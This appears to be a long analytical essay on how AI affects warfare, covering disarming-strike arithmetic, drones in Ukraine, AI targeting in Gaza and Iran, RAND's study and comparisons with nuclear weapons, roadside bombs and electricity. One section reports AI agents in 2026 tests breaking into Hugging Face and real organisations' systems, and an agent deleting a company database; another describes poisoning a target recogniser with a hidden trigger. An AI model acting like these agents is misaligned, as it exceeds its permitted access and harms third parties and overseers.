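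To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to find it, tell it apart from decoys, follow it until a weapon arrives and hit it. AI could plausibly help most with the search, by combining satellite pictures, radar and intercepted signals faster than human analysts can. Following the launcher is harder, because a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres in the half hour that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive.

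Suppose the victim has 50 launchers and the attacker destroys each with a probability of 95%. If the results are independent, the expected number of survivors is:

50 × 0.05 = 2.5

The chance that none survives is:

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher therefore has a 92% chance of leaving at least one intact. A single surviving missile could destroy a city. The table shows the success rate an attacker would need.

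| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

Even 95% is hard to reach. If finding, identifying, following and hitting a launcher each succeed 95% of the time, all four succeed only 81% of the time, and about nine launchers survive.

The calculation assumes that the attacker's failures have nothing to do with one another. In practice, they may share a cause. If the same AI system looks for all 50 launchers, a decoy that fools it once could fool it everywhere. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the system works as planned and destroys each launcher with a probability of 99.5%. There is also a 10% chance that the victim has found a way to mislead it, and then the probability for each launcher drops to 54.5%. The average is still 95%, and the expected number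 of survivors is still 2.5. But the chance that none survives is now:

0.9 × 0.995^50 + 0.1 × 0.545^50 ≈ 0.70

Correlation raises the attacker's chance of complete success from 8% to 70%, but it also creates a 10% chance that about 23 launchers survive. A desperate leader might prefer that gamble to the near certainty that a few launchers survive.

The same arithmetic applies if the attacker does not know how good its system is. A leader who thinks there is a 90% chance the true figure is 99.5% and a 10% chance it is 54.5% faces the same odds. Exercises cannot fully remove this doubt, because the attacker cannot rehearse against the enemy's real forces as they would behave in a war. Becoming confident enough in the system may therefore be the hardest step in a disarming strike, though an overconfident leader might attack anyway.

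Missile defence makes the problem worse, because a defence that would be hopeless against 50 missiles could look useful against two or three. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and the attacker shoots down 80% of them, the chance that each launcher gets a missile through is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. If failures are independent, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 8% to 61%.

A state might also attack without expecting complete success. If its leaders were convinced nuclear war was about to begin anyway, they might prefer facing 2.5 missiles to facing 50. AI could therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if it couldn't find every launcher.

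### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks, and France and Britain rely on them for all or nearly all of their nuclear deterrence. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century at today's pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one made its first patrol, the science of finding them would be about fifty years beyond what planners had expected the submarines to face at the end of their service.

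They offer this as a scenario. The closest evidence they cite is research on sensors that detect the slight change a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. AI can help separate this signal from background noise and may help find better materials for the sensors. However, they know of no confirmed breakthrough.

Physics also limits how much a better magnetic sensor can help. The magnetic signal falls roughly with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive can detect a submarine only ten times as far away. Suppose today's sensor works at one kilometre and covers about three square kilometres. The better one would cover about 314 square kilometres, and a navy would still need almost 10,000 of them to watch a patrol area of three million square kilometres. It would also have to power them and collect their data, and its rival would probably notice. Other kinds of sensor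 have different limits, and a navy could search a smaller area if it knew where to begin.

Militaries can protect hidden forces by moving launchers more often, building decoys, varying their routines and feeding false data to the systems that look for them. RAND researchers list hiding versus finding as one of four military contests that AI may reshape, and AI can help the hider too. Having more launchers also helps. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, a force of 100 instead of 50 leaves five survivors on average and only a 0.6% chance of none.

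Other countermeasures are dangerous. A government that fears a disarming strike may plan to fire its missiles as soon as its radars indicate an attack, or let lower-ranking officers fire them if they lose contact with the capital. Both make a disarming strike less likely to work, but a false alarm or a cyberattack on the warning system could then start a war.

Fear of losing a deterrent can cause trouble long before anyone can take it away. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They expect states to threaten sabotage against any AI project that might give a rival complete dominance, and think these threats could deter such projects. Pruet and colleagues add that the danger of an attack depends on how AI improves. A state that is behind has little reason to attack if progress is gradual, but attacking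 its rival's data centres first becomes more attractive if it expects one sudden jump to be decisive.

### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models, which any state can run, give a rough measure of how long rivals would need to catch up with a state that gains an advantage from AI. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models in mid-2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

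How far Kimi K3 trails the leading American models depends on the measure. It finished the 32-step attack once in ten runs, and Moonshot released it 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By the average number of steps completed, though, it was close to Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. On ExploitBench, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 gained full control of a target in none of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in an average of 20. AISI cautions that open-weight developers may not be able to match the large jumps of April 2026 as quickly as they matched earlier ones.

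Six months is a reasonable estimate for a lead in cyber capability, counting from the day of release. This is close to 80,000 Hours' estimate that Chinese models in general lag by six and a half months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a state six months behind can automate tasks about 40% as long as the leader can. That is a real disadvantage, but a much smaller one than having no atomic bomb when a rival has one.

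Release dates can understate or overstate a country's lead in AI. A company may use a model privately for months before selling it, so its government could have a longer lead than the published dates suggest. A rival state may also have private models better than anything its companies publish. The open-weight gap is most reliable for estimating when a capability becomes available to everyone, including small states and criminals.

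A state can also lead in AI models but trail in fielded forces. Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, and compared an army that cannot do so to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. An army has to integrate and test a model, as Elbaum noted, but it also has to train people to use it and decide what it may do without human approval. Suppose one state gets a new model in January and needs two years to put it into service, while its rival gets an equally good model in July and needs only one year. The rival's forces will have the model six months earlier.

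A six-month lead in AI models matters most in cyber operations, where a prepared team could use a new model within days. In most other areas of war, an army needs more than six months just to approve a purchase. The Marines in Iraq, for example, waited more than 18 months for the first contract for a truck.

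## Military AI in use: who has been surprised

Armed forces have used AI in at least three recent wars, mainly to guide drones in Ukraine and to choose targets in Gaza and Iran. The evidence is better for drones, because anyone who captures one can take it apart and see what its software does. Most of what outsiders know about AI inside headquarters comes from officials, the companies that sell it, or anonymous officers.

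### Drones in Ukraine

Russian jamming often breaks the radio link between a Ukrainian drone and its pilot shortly before impact, but software can then finish the attack. The pilot selects a target while the link still works, and the drone's computer stores what the target looks like. The computer then finds the target in each new camera image and steers to keep it in the centre. Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, writes in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that many Ukrainian drones can fly the last several hundred metres without a pilot.

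The saving could be large. In the earlier example, destroying a vehicle took twelve drones worth $6,000 in total. If guidance doubled the share of drones that arrive, six would be enough, and Ukraine would save money as long as guidance added less than $500 to the price of each. The doubling is an assumption, and smoke, fog or a good decoy would reduce the benefit.

Ukraine also builds drones that can fly up to 600 miles without satellite navigation, by comparing their camera views with stored satellite pictures. American cruise missiles used a similar method in the 1980s, but a country can now put it in a cheap drone.

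Russia had relied heavily on jamming, which is less useful against drones whose software needs no radio link. But Russian engineers knew the problem well, since their own fibre-optic drones avoided jamming by a different method. Many drones also still had human pilots. Scharre said in a 2024 talk, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, that people remotely controlled most of the drones in Ukraine, and in 2026 he still describes most drones as remotely piloted or having only simple automation.

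Arquilla gives AI more credit in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an August 2026 essay. He reports that a single Ukrainian operator now often guides several drones to the battle area and leaves the final attack to software. He believes such drones helped hold the Russians to a slower daily advance than the British managed on the Somme in 1916. Drones have changed the war, and Scharre says they now cause most Russian casualties, but the separate effect of AI is much harder to see. The front also barely moved in 2023, when few drones could guide themselves, and Ukraine now makes about four million drones a year, so the number of drones alone might explain most of the effect.

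### Target selection in Gaza

Israel used at least two AI systems to find targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The Gospel recommends buildings and other sites to bomb, while Lavender rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*, analysts received reports from these systems and decided whether each object qualified as a target. A more senior intelligence officer could then confirm the strike.

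In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the website Local Call described a much hastier practice, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people, that about 10% of its marks were wrong (up to about 3,700 people), and that someone might spend 20 seconds on a name before approving it. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined every target independently. Nobody can settle this without the military's records, but in both accounts, software helped to produce targets.

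Hamas expected heavy bombing and had spent years digging tunnels, but it may not have expected Israel to keep finding new targets for so long. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until early 2023, said that the Gospel, an AI targeting system, produced 100 targets a day during a short war in 2021, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. Kochavi was making a claim about his own project, and his figures don't show how many of the targets were worth hitting.

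The extra targets did not decide the war. When a ceasefire began in October 2025, after two years of fighting, Hamas still controlled part of Gaza. Arquilla blames AI for much of the killing of civilians, because he thinks officers tend to defer to the software. The rules they worked under probably mattered at least as much. Some of the officers who spoke to +972 said the army had accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a single junior fighter. Because names were supplied faster, such a rule was far deadlier than it would have been with a short list.

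### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and the fighting stopped on 8 April. Scharre gives these figures for the 39 days:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| American strikes | more than 13,000 |
| Missiles launched by Iran | more than 2,200 |
| Drones launched by Iran | more than 4,400 |
| American aircraft destroyed or damaged by Iranian attacks | at least 8 |
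| American service members killed | 7 |

The aircraft included a $300 million E-3, a large radar plane that detects other aircraft. The United States has only 15 E-3s left. When Scharre published his article in June, the Iranian government was still in power and tightly controlled the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. He concluded that the United States had not achieved its objectives.

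In *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War*, Feldstein (2026) calls the scope and scale of AI-enabled conflict in this war unique. By then, Project Maven had grown into the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen. It now includes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Scharre says the military used AI to rank targets and plan which aircraft and weapons should attack them, often after the aircraft had taken off. He thinks this was probably the first significant use of language models on the battlefield.

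Outsiders know less about which models did what. The Daily Star's *When the smart battlefield turns blind* points out that no public document independently verifies the role Anthropic's Claude played in classified systems. Pakistan Monthly Review (2026) quotes Brad Cooper, the American commander for the region, who was responsible for the campaign, as saying that AI lets his staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" and decide faster than the enemy can react. His statement is about speed. The Pentagon also reports that more than a million of its people have used AI models, but this figure measures activity, not results. The GAO had already found the same weakness in the effort against roadside bombs.

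Several accounts credit AI with success in Iran. *AI and Modern Wars* (Peng, 2026) cites Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University, who says that AI shortens the "kill chain", the steps between identifying a target and destroying it. Peng's example is the strike that reportedly killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Small Wars Journal's *The Iran War* (2026) describes AI as central to the conflict and reports that American aircraft struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day.

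Neither example is strong evidence. American planners had studied Iran for decades, so they could have prepared most of the first day's target list long before. *Wars Are Hard to Win* (2026) recounts that Israel hacked traffic cameras in Tehran to track Khamenei. Software can search hours of video far faster than people can, but someone first had to get into the cameras, which is ordinary espionage. AI is more likely to have made a difference later in the campaign, when targets moved and planners had to change plans within minutes.

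The Iranians had reason to expect precise attacks on their leaders, because Israel had killed several of their top commanders in June 2025. Even so, they failed to protect Khamenei. His death may have been a tactical surprise, but the government survived it and kept fighting.

The Americans had unpleasant surprises too. Iran hit bases far behind the front, and its attacks badly depleted the American stock of interceptors. Scharre says the United States fired about half of its Patriot missiles and 50 to 80% of those for THAAD, another missile-defence system. A $4 million Patriot costs more than 100 times as much as the $35,000 drone it may have to shoot down. Navies had already faced this problem in the Red Sea, and Iran had threatened for decades to close the Strait of Hormuz. Scharre argued in *The End of American Military Dominance*, a July 2026 podcast, that the outcome should not seem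 surprising.

Some of his figures are hard to reconcile. He calls missile defences effective and says that the United States, Israel and the Gulf states shot down 1,700 Iranian missiles and drones. But Iran launched more than 6,600, so the defenders would have stopped only about a quarter. The interception count may date from early in the war or cover only some of the weapons.

On the third day, Iran struck a less familiar kind of target, Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to *The AI Struggle for Middle Earth in the U.S.-Israel War on Iran* (Athanasiadis, 2026). An army that runs its software in commercial data centres gives its enemy a new reason to attack them, and their size and known addresses make them easy to find.

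### Why AI did not bring victory

Scharre and Arquilla agree that the campaign failed politically, but they explain the failure differently. Scharre thinks the United States is losing its technological lead because cheap drones and AI spread too quickly for any country to keep them to itself. He expects China's military to have equally good models within months, and wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and change how it fights. Arquilla thinks the mistake was strategic bombing, meaning attacks on an enemy's homeland to make the enemy give in. He argues that strategic bombing has seldom won a war by itself, from Korea and Vietnam to the American bombing of the Taliban in 2001, and that AI cannot change that.

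Scharre and Arquilla disagree even about older wars. Scharre calls precision weapons and stealth invaluable in the 1991 Gulf War, while Arquilla says bombing Iraq's cities and infrastructure did little to help the troops on the ground. Both could be right, since bombing an army in the desert is different from bombing power stations.

Arquilla's explanation fits the Iran war better. More than 13,000 strikes did not make Iran surrender, so the American problem was not a shortage of targets or slow planning. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* similarly argues that the United States lacked a strategy for turning military force into the political outcome it wanted. Scharre is more convincing about American losses, but AI explains little there too. He reports that missiles destroyed the E-3 and hit five refuelling aircraft, and nothing in his account suggests that Iran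 needed advanced AI to do it.

AI may still have helped the Americans. Without it they might have struck fewer targets or lost more aircraft, but no one has published a comparison. Arquilla expects AI to help more when it supports troops in battle, and he points to Ukraine and to a 2019 wargame at Fort Benning in which a small force that left its reconnaissance to AI beat a much larger one. One wargame is weak evidence, though it involved the kind of task where a quicker answer can decide the result.

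### RAND's four competitions

Five weeks before the Iran war, RAND published a broader study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026). Burdette and six colleagues divided warfare into contests that occur in almost every kind of battle and reasoned about how AI might change each one. They call their assessment preliminary, and they relied on theory, history and simple models because few wars had yet tested the technology.

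#### Quantity and quality

The authors expect AI to favour quantity, because uncrewed weapons are becoming both cheaper and more capable. Their main tool is the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. Suppose A advanced aircraft fight B cheap ones, and every aircraft can attack at once. If a and b are the rates at which each kind destroys the other, the losses are:

dA/dt = −bB  
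dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the fight, so the advanced side wins only if aA² is larger than bB². A side with aircraft nine times as effective therefore loses to an enemy with just over three times as many. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives RAND's example of 300 excellent aircraft against 950 cheap ones:

9 × 300² = 810,000  
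950² = 902,500

The side with the cheaper aircraft wins, with about 304 aircraft left (√92,500). RAND estimates that a J-20, China's advanced crewed fighter, could cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. At that ratio, three robotic fighters would cost 64% as much as one J-20.

The result depends on every aircraft being able to join the fight. ScienceBlog describes the advanced jets as able to kill nine opponents for each jet lost. If that ratio held regardless of numbers, 300 jets could destroy 2,700 opponents, and the 950 opposing aircraft would lose. In the model, the 950 win because their numbers let them destroy the jets quickly, which limits the jets to about two kills per loss. Long-range missiles, or drones too slow to reach the fight together, would weaken that effect.

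RAND took the nine-to-one figure from the German Me 262 jet and the American P-51 fighter of 1945, and treats it as roughly the largest advantage a side could expect over a capable opponent. Israel far exceeded that ratio against Syria in June 1982, shooting down about 80 aircraft without losing one in air combat. Syria was not Israel's equal, so RAND's limit may still hold between great powers. But planners cannot always tell beforehand whether an opponent is their country's equal.

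#### Hiding and finding

AI can combine reports from many sensors quickly, which should help the side that is searching. According to a RAND paper, the side that is hiding can respond with "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys, send false radio traffic and schedule troop movements for when no satellite is overhead.

They add that combining sensor reports is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can always solve large cases quickly. If three sensors each report 20 objects, there are (20!)², or about 6 × 10³⁶, ways to match the reports. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a computer need not check every combination and an army may need only a good guess. The more practical limit is that a computer cannot analyse information its sensors never collected.

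#### Command and cyber operations

The study favours mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and their subordinates decide how to achieve it. This is because senior officers and front-line units know different things, and faster computers do not change that. The study does not expect AI to put one headquarters in control of everything or to leave every unit on its own.

In cyber operations, the authors expect AI to help defenders most in the long run, by producing software with fewer flaws. An attacker needs only one flaw, so removing most of them before release would help the defender more than patching them later. But an attacker who takes over the defender's AI gains access to everything it protects. The benefit of better software may also take many years to arrive, since armed forces keep old software in service.

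The Iran war is an early test of the RAND study. Iran's large salvos depleted the stock of expensive interceptors, as the study's argument about quantity would predict. More than 13,000 strikes did not stop Iran from hitting back, which suggests that hiding still works. But Iran managed both with mostly older technology, so the war supports the study's claims about quantity and hiding more than its claims about AI.

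Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* lists the study's recommendations, including planning for adaptive enemies and not counting on being first to give the United States an unassailable lead.

### Faulty torpedoes

A new weapon can surprise the force that uses it. American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which had three serious faults. It ran about three metres deeper than set, so it often passed under the target. Its magnetic exploder, designed to go off beneath a ship's hull, went off too early or not at all. Its contact exploder tended to fail when the torpedo hit a ship squarely, because the impact jammed the firing pin.

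Each fault helped to hide the others. More torpedoes exploded early after submariners corrected the depth, and when they then switched off the magnetic exploder, more hit ships without exploding. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired nine torpedoes at a stationary Japanese ship from an ideal position, and none exploded.

The Navy had hardly tested the weapon with live warheads before the war, because torpedoes were expensive. It also kept the magnetic exploder so secret that few crews had trained with it. When captains complained, the Bureau of Ordnance, which had developed the torpedo, tended to blame their aim. Officers in the Pacific eventually did their own tests, firing torpedoes through a fishing net in June 1942 to measure how deep they ran. In 1943 they dropped dummy warheads from a crane onto steel plates. Reliable torpedoes reached the submarines in the autumn of 1943, almost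 two years after Pearl Harbor.

The faulty torpedoes surprised American crews and helped many Japanese ships escape, but they did not change who won. The United States could withstand two years of bad torpedoes because it could replace its losses and had time to find the faults. A force that depends on winning in the first week would not have time to do either.

### Bad data and wrong targets

Davis lists several ways in which military AI might cause strategic surprise without any enemy breakthrough. Corrupted data is among the hardest to detect, because people often cannot see how a neural network reached its answer. Suppose an enemy slips altered pictures into a target recogniser's training data, so that it learns to classify any truck with a certain mark on its roof as civilian. Tests that leave out the mark will not reveal the flaw, and the recogniser will misclassify the enemy's trucks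 once they carry the mark.

Data can also be wrong without enemy interference. According to Arquilla, a strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School killed 150 people, 120 of them children, on the first day of the Iran war. He says that critics blamed AI for using data from before the school opened a decade ago next to a Revolutionary Guard base, and that nobody checked recent satellite pictures. If his account of the cause is right, both software and people failed. An outdated map can cause the same mistake, as when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

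Arquilla adds that air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals. If each case involved one American strike, they would make up about 0.3% of the total. That figure leaves out homes and public places, and it doesn't show whether AI made such errors more or less common, because there is no comparable campaign without AI. Even if planners chose the right target 99% of the time, 13,000 strikes would include 130 mistakes. Davis warns that any one of them could have strategic consequences, such as retaliation.

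### Unexpected interactions

Two systems that each work as intended can produce bad results together. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two online booksellers were asking millions of dollars for the same book about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the second seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Together, the two rules raised both prices by about 27% each round, until one passed $23 million.

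Davis fears the same kind of effect on a battlefield, where AI systems from different services, allies and enemies will interact for the first time. Automated weapons have already caused such accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after its computer classified the plane as an incoming missile. The Tornado had apparently not sent the signal identifying it as friendly. Nobody had foreseen this combination of faults, though neither system was AI in the modern sense.

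Enemy systems make the problem worse because no one can test against them in peacetime. If one side's drones treat a sudden approach as an attack, and the other side's drones approach whenever they lose sight of something, a small incident could escalate before any commander orders a shot.

### Speed and diplomacy

Davis's example of useful delay is the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 19 October 1962, General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that he saw no solution except immediate military action. Nine days later, the American and Soviet governments settled the crisis through diplomacy. An AI system that produced a finished attack plan on the first morning might have made LeMay's advice harder to resist, although Kennedy could still have refused.

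Arquilla worries about the pace of individual strikes. He calculates that 500 targets a day left just under three minutes to consider each one. The American air force hopes eventually to strike 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave less than four seconds. His figures assume that people consider the targets one after another. If 20 teams worked at once, each target would get almost an hour at 500 a day and 72 seconds at 1,000 an hour. The time available for each target therefore depends as much on the number of trained reviewers as on the number of targets, and an army that buys faster software without adding reviewers gives its officers less time to find a mistake.

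Arquilla also reports a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in which Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 played 21 simulated crises. Tactical nuclear weapons featured in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. Arquilla concludes that AI has no moral abhorrence of nuclear war. The result is worrying, but the models were playing a game, and its rules may have encouraged escalation. The study is better evidence that such a model shouldn't advise a president unsupervised than it is of how a government using one would act.

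### AI agents that surprised their developers

Foreign Policy (2026) warns that general-purpose models can fail in new ways and are vulnerable to manipulation. An AI agent can also do damage before anyone notices. Scharre mentions one that, in April 2026, deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds.

Two leading AI developers were surprised on a larger scale that year. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that it had been attacked that month. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined it. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

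The incidents happened while developers were testing the agents' ability to attack computers. They were not military operations, and no government had ordered them. They provide little evidence about AI systems that schedule repairs or read maps, but they are more relevant to an army that wants AI for cyberattack, because it would need agents with much the same skills. The developers had built the models and could examine their records, yet they took days or months to learn what had happened. An army could have less insight into a model it had bought, and if its agents entered a neutral country's network, that country might find out before the army did.

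## How far the historical comparisons hold for AI

Writers predicting how AI will affect war usually compare it to an older technology, most often the atomic bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that Elon Musk called AI a significantly higher risk than nuclear weapons, and that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Less dramatic comparisons, to the roadside bomb and to electricity, lead to quite different forecasts.

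The table separates frontier models from cheap autonomous weapons, such as self-guiding drones, because the two differ in almost every row.

| | Atomic bomb | Roadside bomb | Frontier AI models | Cheap autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Strong against Japan, weak against Soviet spies | Little to hide | Possible until release | Brief, since enemies capture wreckage |
| Cost of entry | About $2 billion | A few hundred dollars | Very high to build, low to copy | Hundreds of dollars each |
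| Visible threshold | Enough material for one bomb | None | None agreed | None visible from outside |
| Speed of diffusion | Four years to the next state | Fast among bomb-makers | About six months | Months |
| Ease of defence | No defence ready | Partial and costly | Unsettled | Partial |
| Need for new organisation | Large to build, small to use | Small for bombers, large for their targets | Large | Moderate, but large for swarms |
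| Who controls development | One government | Many small groups | A few companies | Many firms, workshops and states |

### The entries for AI

A company can keep a frontier model to itself for months, but rivals can begin distilling it once it is on sale. An army that uses self-guiding drones in battle can lose their secrets on the first day if the enemy captures one.

The cost of entry depends on whether a state wants to build a model or only use one. Horowitz (2018) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that training an advanced algorithm takes a great deal of computing hardware, while running it takes far less. A state that could never afford to train a frontier model can therefore download and run an open-weight one. The software cost per drone also falls as production grows. If guidance software cost $1 million to develop and went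 into 100,000 drones, it would add $10 to the cost of each.

There is no agreed test for when a frontier model becomes decisive in war. Outsiders may also be unable to tell when a weapon has become autonomous. Horowitz gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that a pilot flies from the ground. A Reaper controlled by an algorithm would look the same in a satellite photograph.

Other states can run a model that matches the leader's at cyberattack about six months after the leader does, and in Ukraine each side has often copied the other's drones within months. The effect on defence is harder to judge. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) treated the effect of drone swarms as an open question. Since then, cheap drones in Ukraine seem to have made it harder to advance than to hold ground, though Ukraine also used them in Operation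 Spider's Web to attack bases far behind the front.

An army can give self-guiding drones to a unit that already flies drones, but it needs new specialists and new rules about who may make which decisions before it can let AI help run a campaign. Governments also have less control over AI than they had over the atomic bomb. In 1945 the American government owned the weapon, the plants and the design, but today it is only one customer of the companies that build frontier models.

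### Testing the nuclear comparison

Experts and officials regularly compare the arrival of superintelligence with the birth of nuclear weapons, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The podcast *The ‘AI as Nuclear Weapons’ Obsession* reports that President Trump and the Department of Energy have repeatedly called American AI development "Manhattan Project 2.0". The technology commentator Siegler notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared selling Nvidia's chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

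People have compared AI efforts of very different sizes to the Manhattan Project. Martin and Halina recount that Ron Brachman, who had directed research on cognitive systems at DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, said at a conference that it would probably take a Manhattan Project to give an AI system the competence of a three-year-old. At the same conference, DARPA announced that it would invest $2 billion in AI over five years. The Manhattan Project also cost $2 billion, but DARPA's programme was about a fourteenth as large after adjusting for inflation.

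Supporters of the nuclear comparison rightly point out that training a frontier AI model takes so much computing power that only a few companies can compete, much as only a state with enormous plants could make bomb material in 1945. But the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium after stealing the bomb's design, whereas a state that stole a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it.

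Supporters also expect sudden gains, and AI could produce them even while improving gradually. Imagine a cyberattack with 32 steps, like the one in AISI's simulated company network, that fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time almost never completes the attack:

0.90^32 ≈ 0.03

If the model has a 98% chance of completing each step, the whole attack succeeds about half the time. At 99%, it succeeds 72% of the time. A modest gain in reliability at each step therefore makes the attacker considerably more dangerous. The calculation exaggerates the effect, because an AI agent can often retry a step that failed.

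This kind of threshold also differs from critical mass because each task has its own threshold. A model might be able to break into office networks well before it could disable an air defence system, so a rival would probably face several smaller surprises and could learn from the early ones.

Critics of the nuclear comparison point to AI's many uses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the comparison raises false hopes of stopping models from spreading and draws too much attention to weapons. Siegler adds that a nuclear weapon has one purpose, or two if deterrence counts. Commercial development widens the difference, since AI companies earn money by selling to as many customers as they can. The makers of the atomic bomb had no such reason to give up their monopoly.

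There may also never be a single event that demonstrates the power of military AI as clearly as Hiroshima demonstrated that of the atomic bomb. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes the "AI effect", the habit of no longer calling something AI once computers can do it, as happened with chess and Go. The physicist Yoshio Nishina could confirm in one visit to Hiroshima that the bomb was atomic, but analysts of the Iran war still can't say how much AI contributed to it.

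The nuclear comparison works best for a private model with a long lead in a field where software can do serious damage by itself. It is a poor guide to weapons that an army has to buy in quantity. It is also little help in predicting how soon rivals will catch up, because they don't need uranium or a reactor to build AI.

### Testing the roadside-bomb comparison

Cheap autonomous weapons resemble roadside bombs in that many groups can buy the parts and experiment at the same time, and the defender often spends more than the attacker. Horowitz argued in 2018, as RAND did later, that large numbers of cheap robotic weapons could reverse the long move towards fewer, better weapons. Small drones in Ukraine have since given his argument some support, although people still control most of them.

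But self-guiding weapons need more industry than a buried artillery shell. Ukraine depends on factories, imported parts and trained programmers, and an enemy can attack all of these. Swarms are harder still. Horowitz points out that a military swarm, unlike drones at a light show, has to work with other aircraft and sensors and reorganise itself when the enemy shoots part of it down.

Drone makers may also be less varied than the Iraqi bomb-makers. Iraq's 160 insurgent cells could try many different ideas. But if as many groups used the same open-weight image recogniser in their drones, a paint pattern that fooled it would work against all of them. The groups could retrain the recogniser, but many small ones would lack the data or the skill.

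The comparison with roadside bombs holds for using frontier models, but not for building them. A small group could use a frontier model to find software flaws but could not build such a model itself. A company can also cut off a customer it catches misusing its model, unless the model is open-weight.

The roadside bomb is a better comparison for drones than the atomic bomb. Armies therefore have reason to expect a long series of new designs and countermeasures, as has happened in Ukraine.

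### AI as electricity

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, argue that AI is more like electricity than any weapon. They define a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, comes to be used almost everywhere, and delivers most of its benefit only after people change other things to suit it. Factory owners saved little energy when they simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and reorganised production. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919.

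The two researchers found similar delays in armed forces. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, but the British fleet did not have radio until 1900, and its worldwide network was still patchy in 1914. Germany did not give its air force a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

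Electricity also changed military power indirectly, by making factories more productive. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and by the war's end its factories were building 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity for such increases, though wartime orders must explain much of Britain's.

Their boldest claim is that general-purpose technologies favour armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them. Russian forces pioneered electronic warfare by jamming Japanese naval radio in 1904, but Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts. In 1914 one of the two main Russian armies at the battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. The Russians lacked the skill to encrypt their radio messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. The Germans took about 100,000 prisoners.

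Russia was also poorer than Britain, which could explain its failure just as well. Ding and Dafoe therefore compare the two countries' submarines, which required a narrower set of skills. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best were as good as foreign ones. The check is sensible, but Russia depended on Germany for submarine engines too, which weakens the comparison. Russia's defeat at Tannenberg also had other causes, including poor cooperation between the two Russian commanders. A comparison of one technology in two countries can illustrate a theory but is too little evidence to establish it.

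Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects may not come until around the 2050s. They expect those effects to come more from communications, logistics and intelligence than from weapons. They also expect them to depend more on a large supply of ordinary AI engineers than on a few brilliant researchers.

### Adoption and institutions

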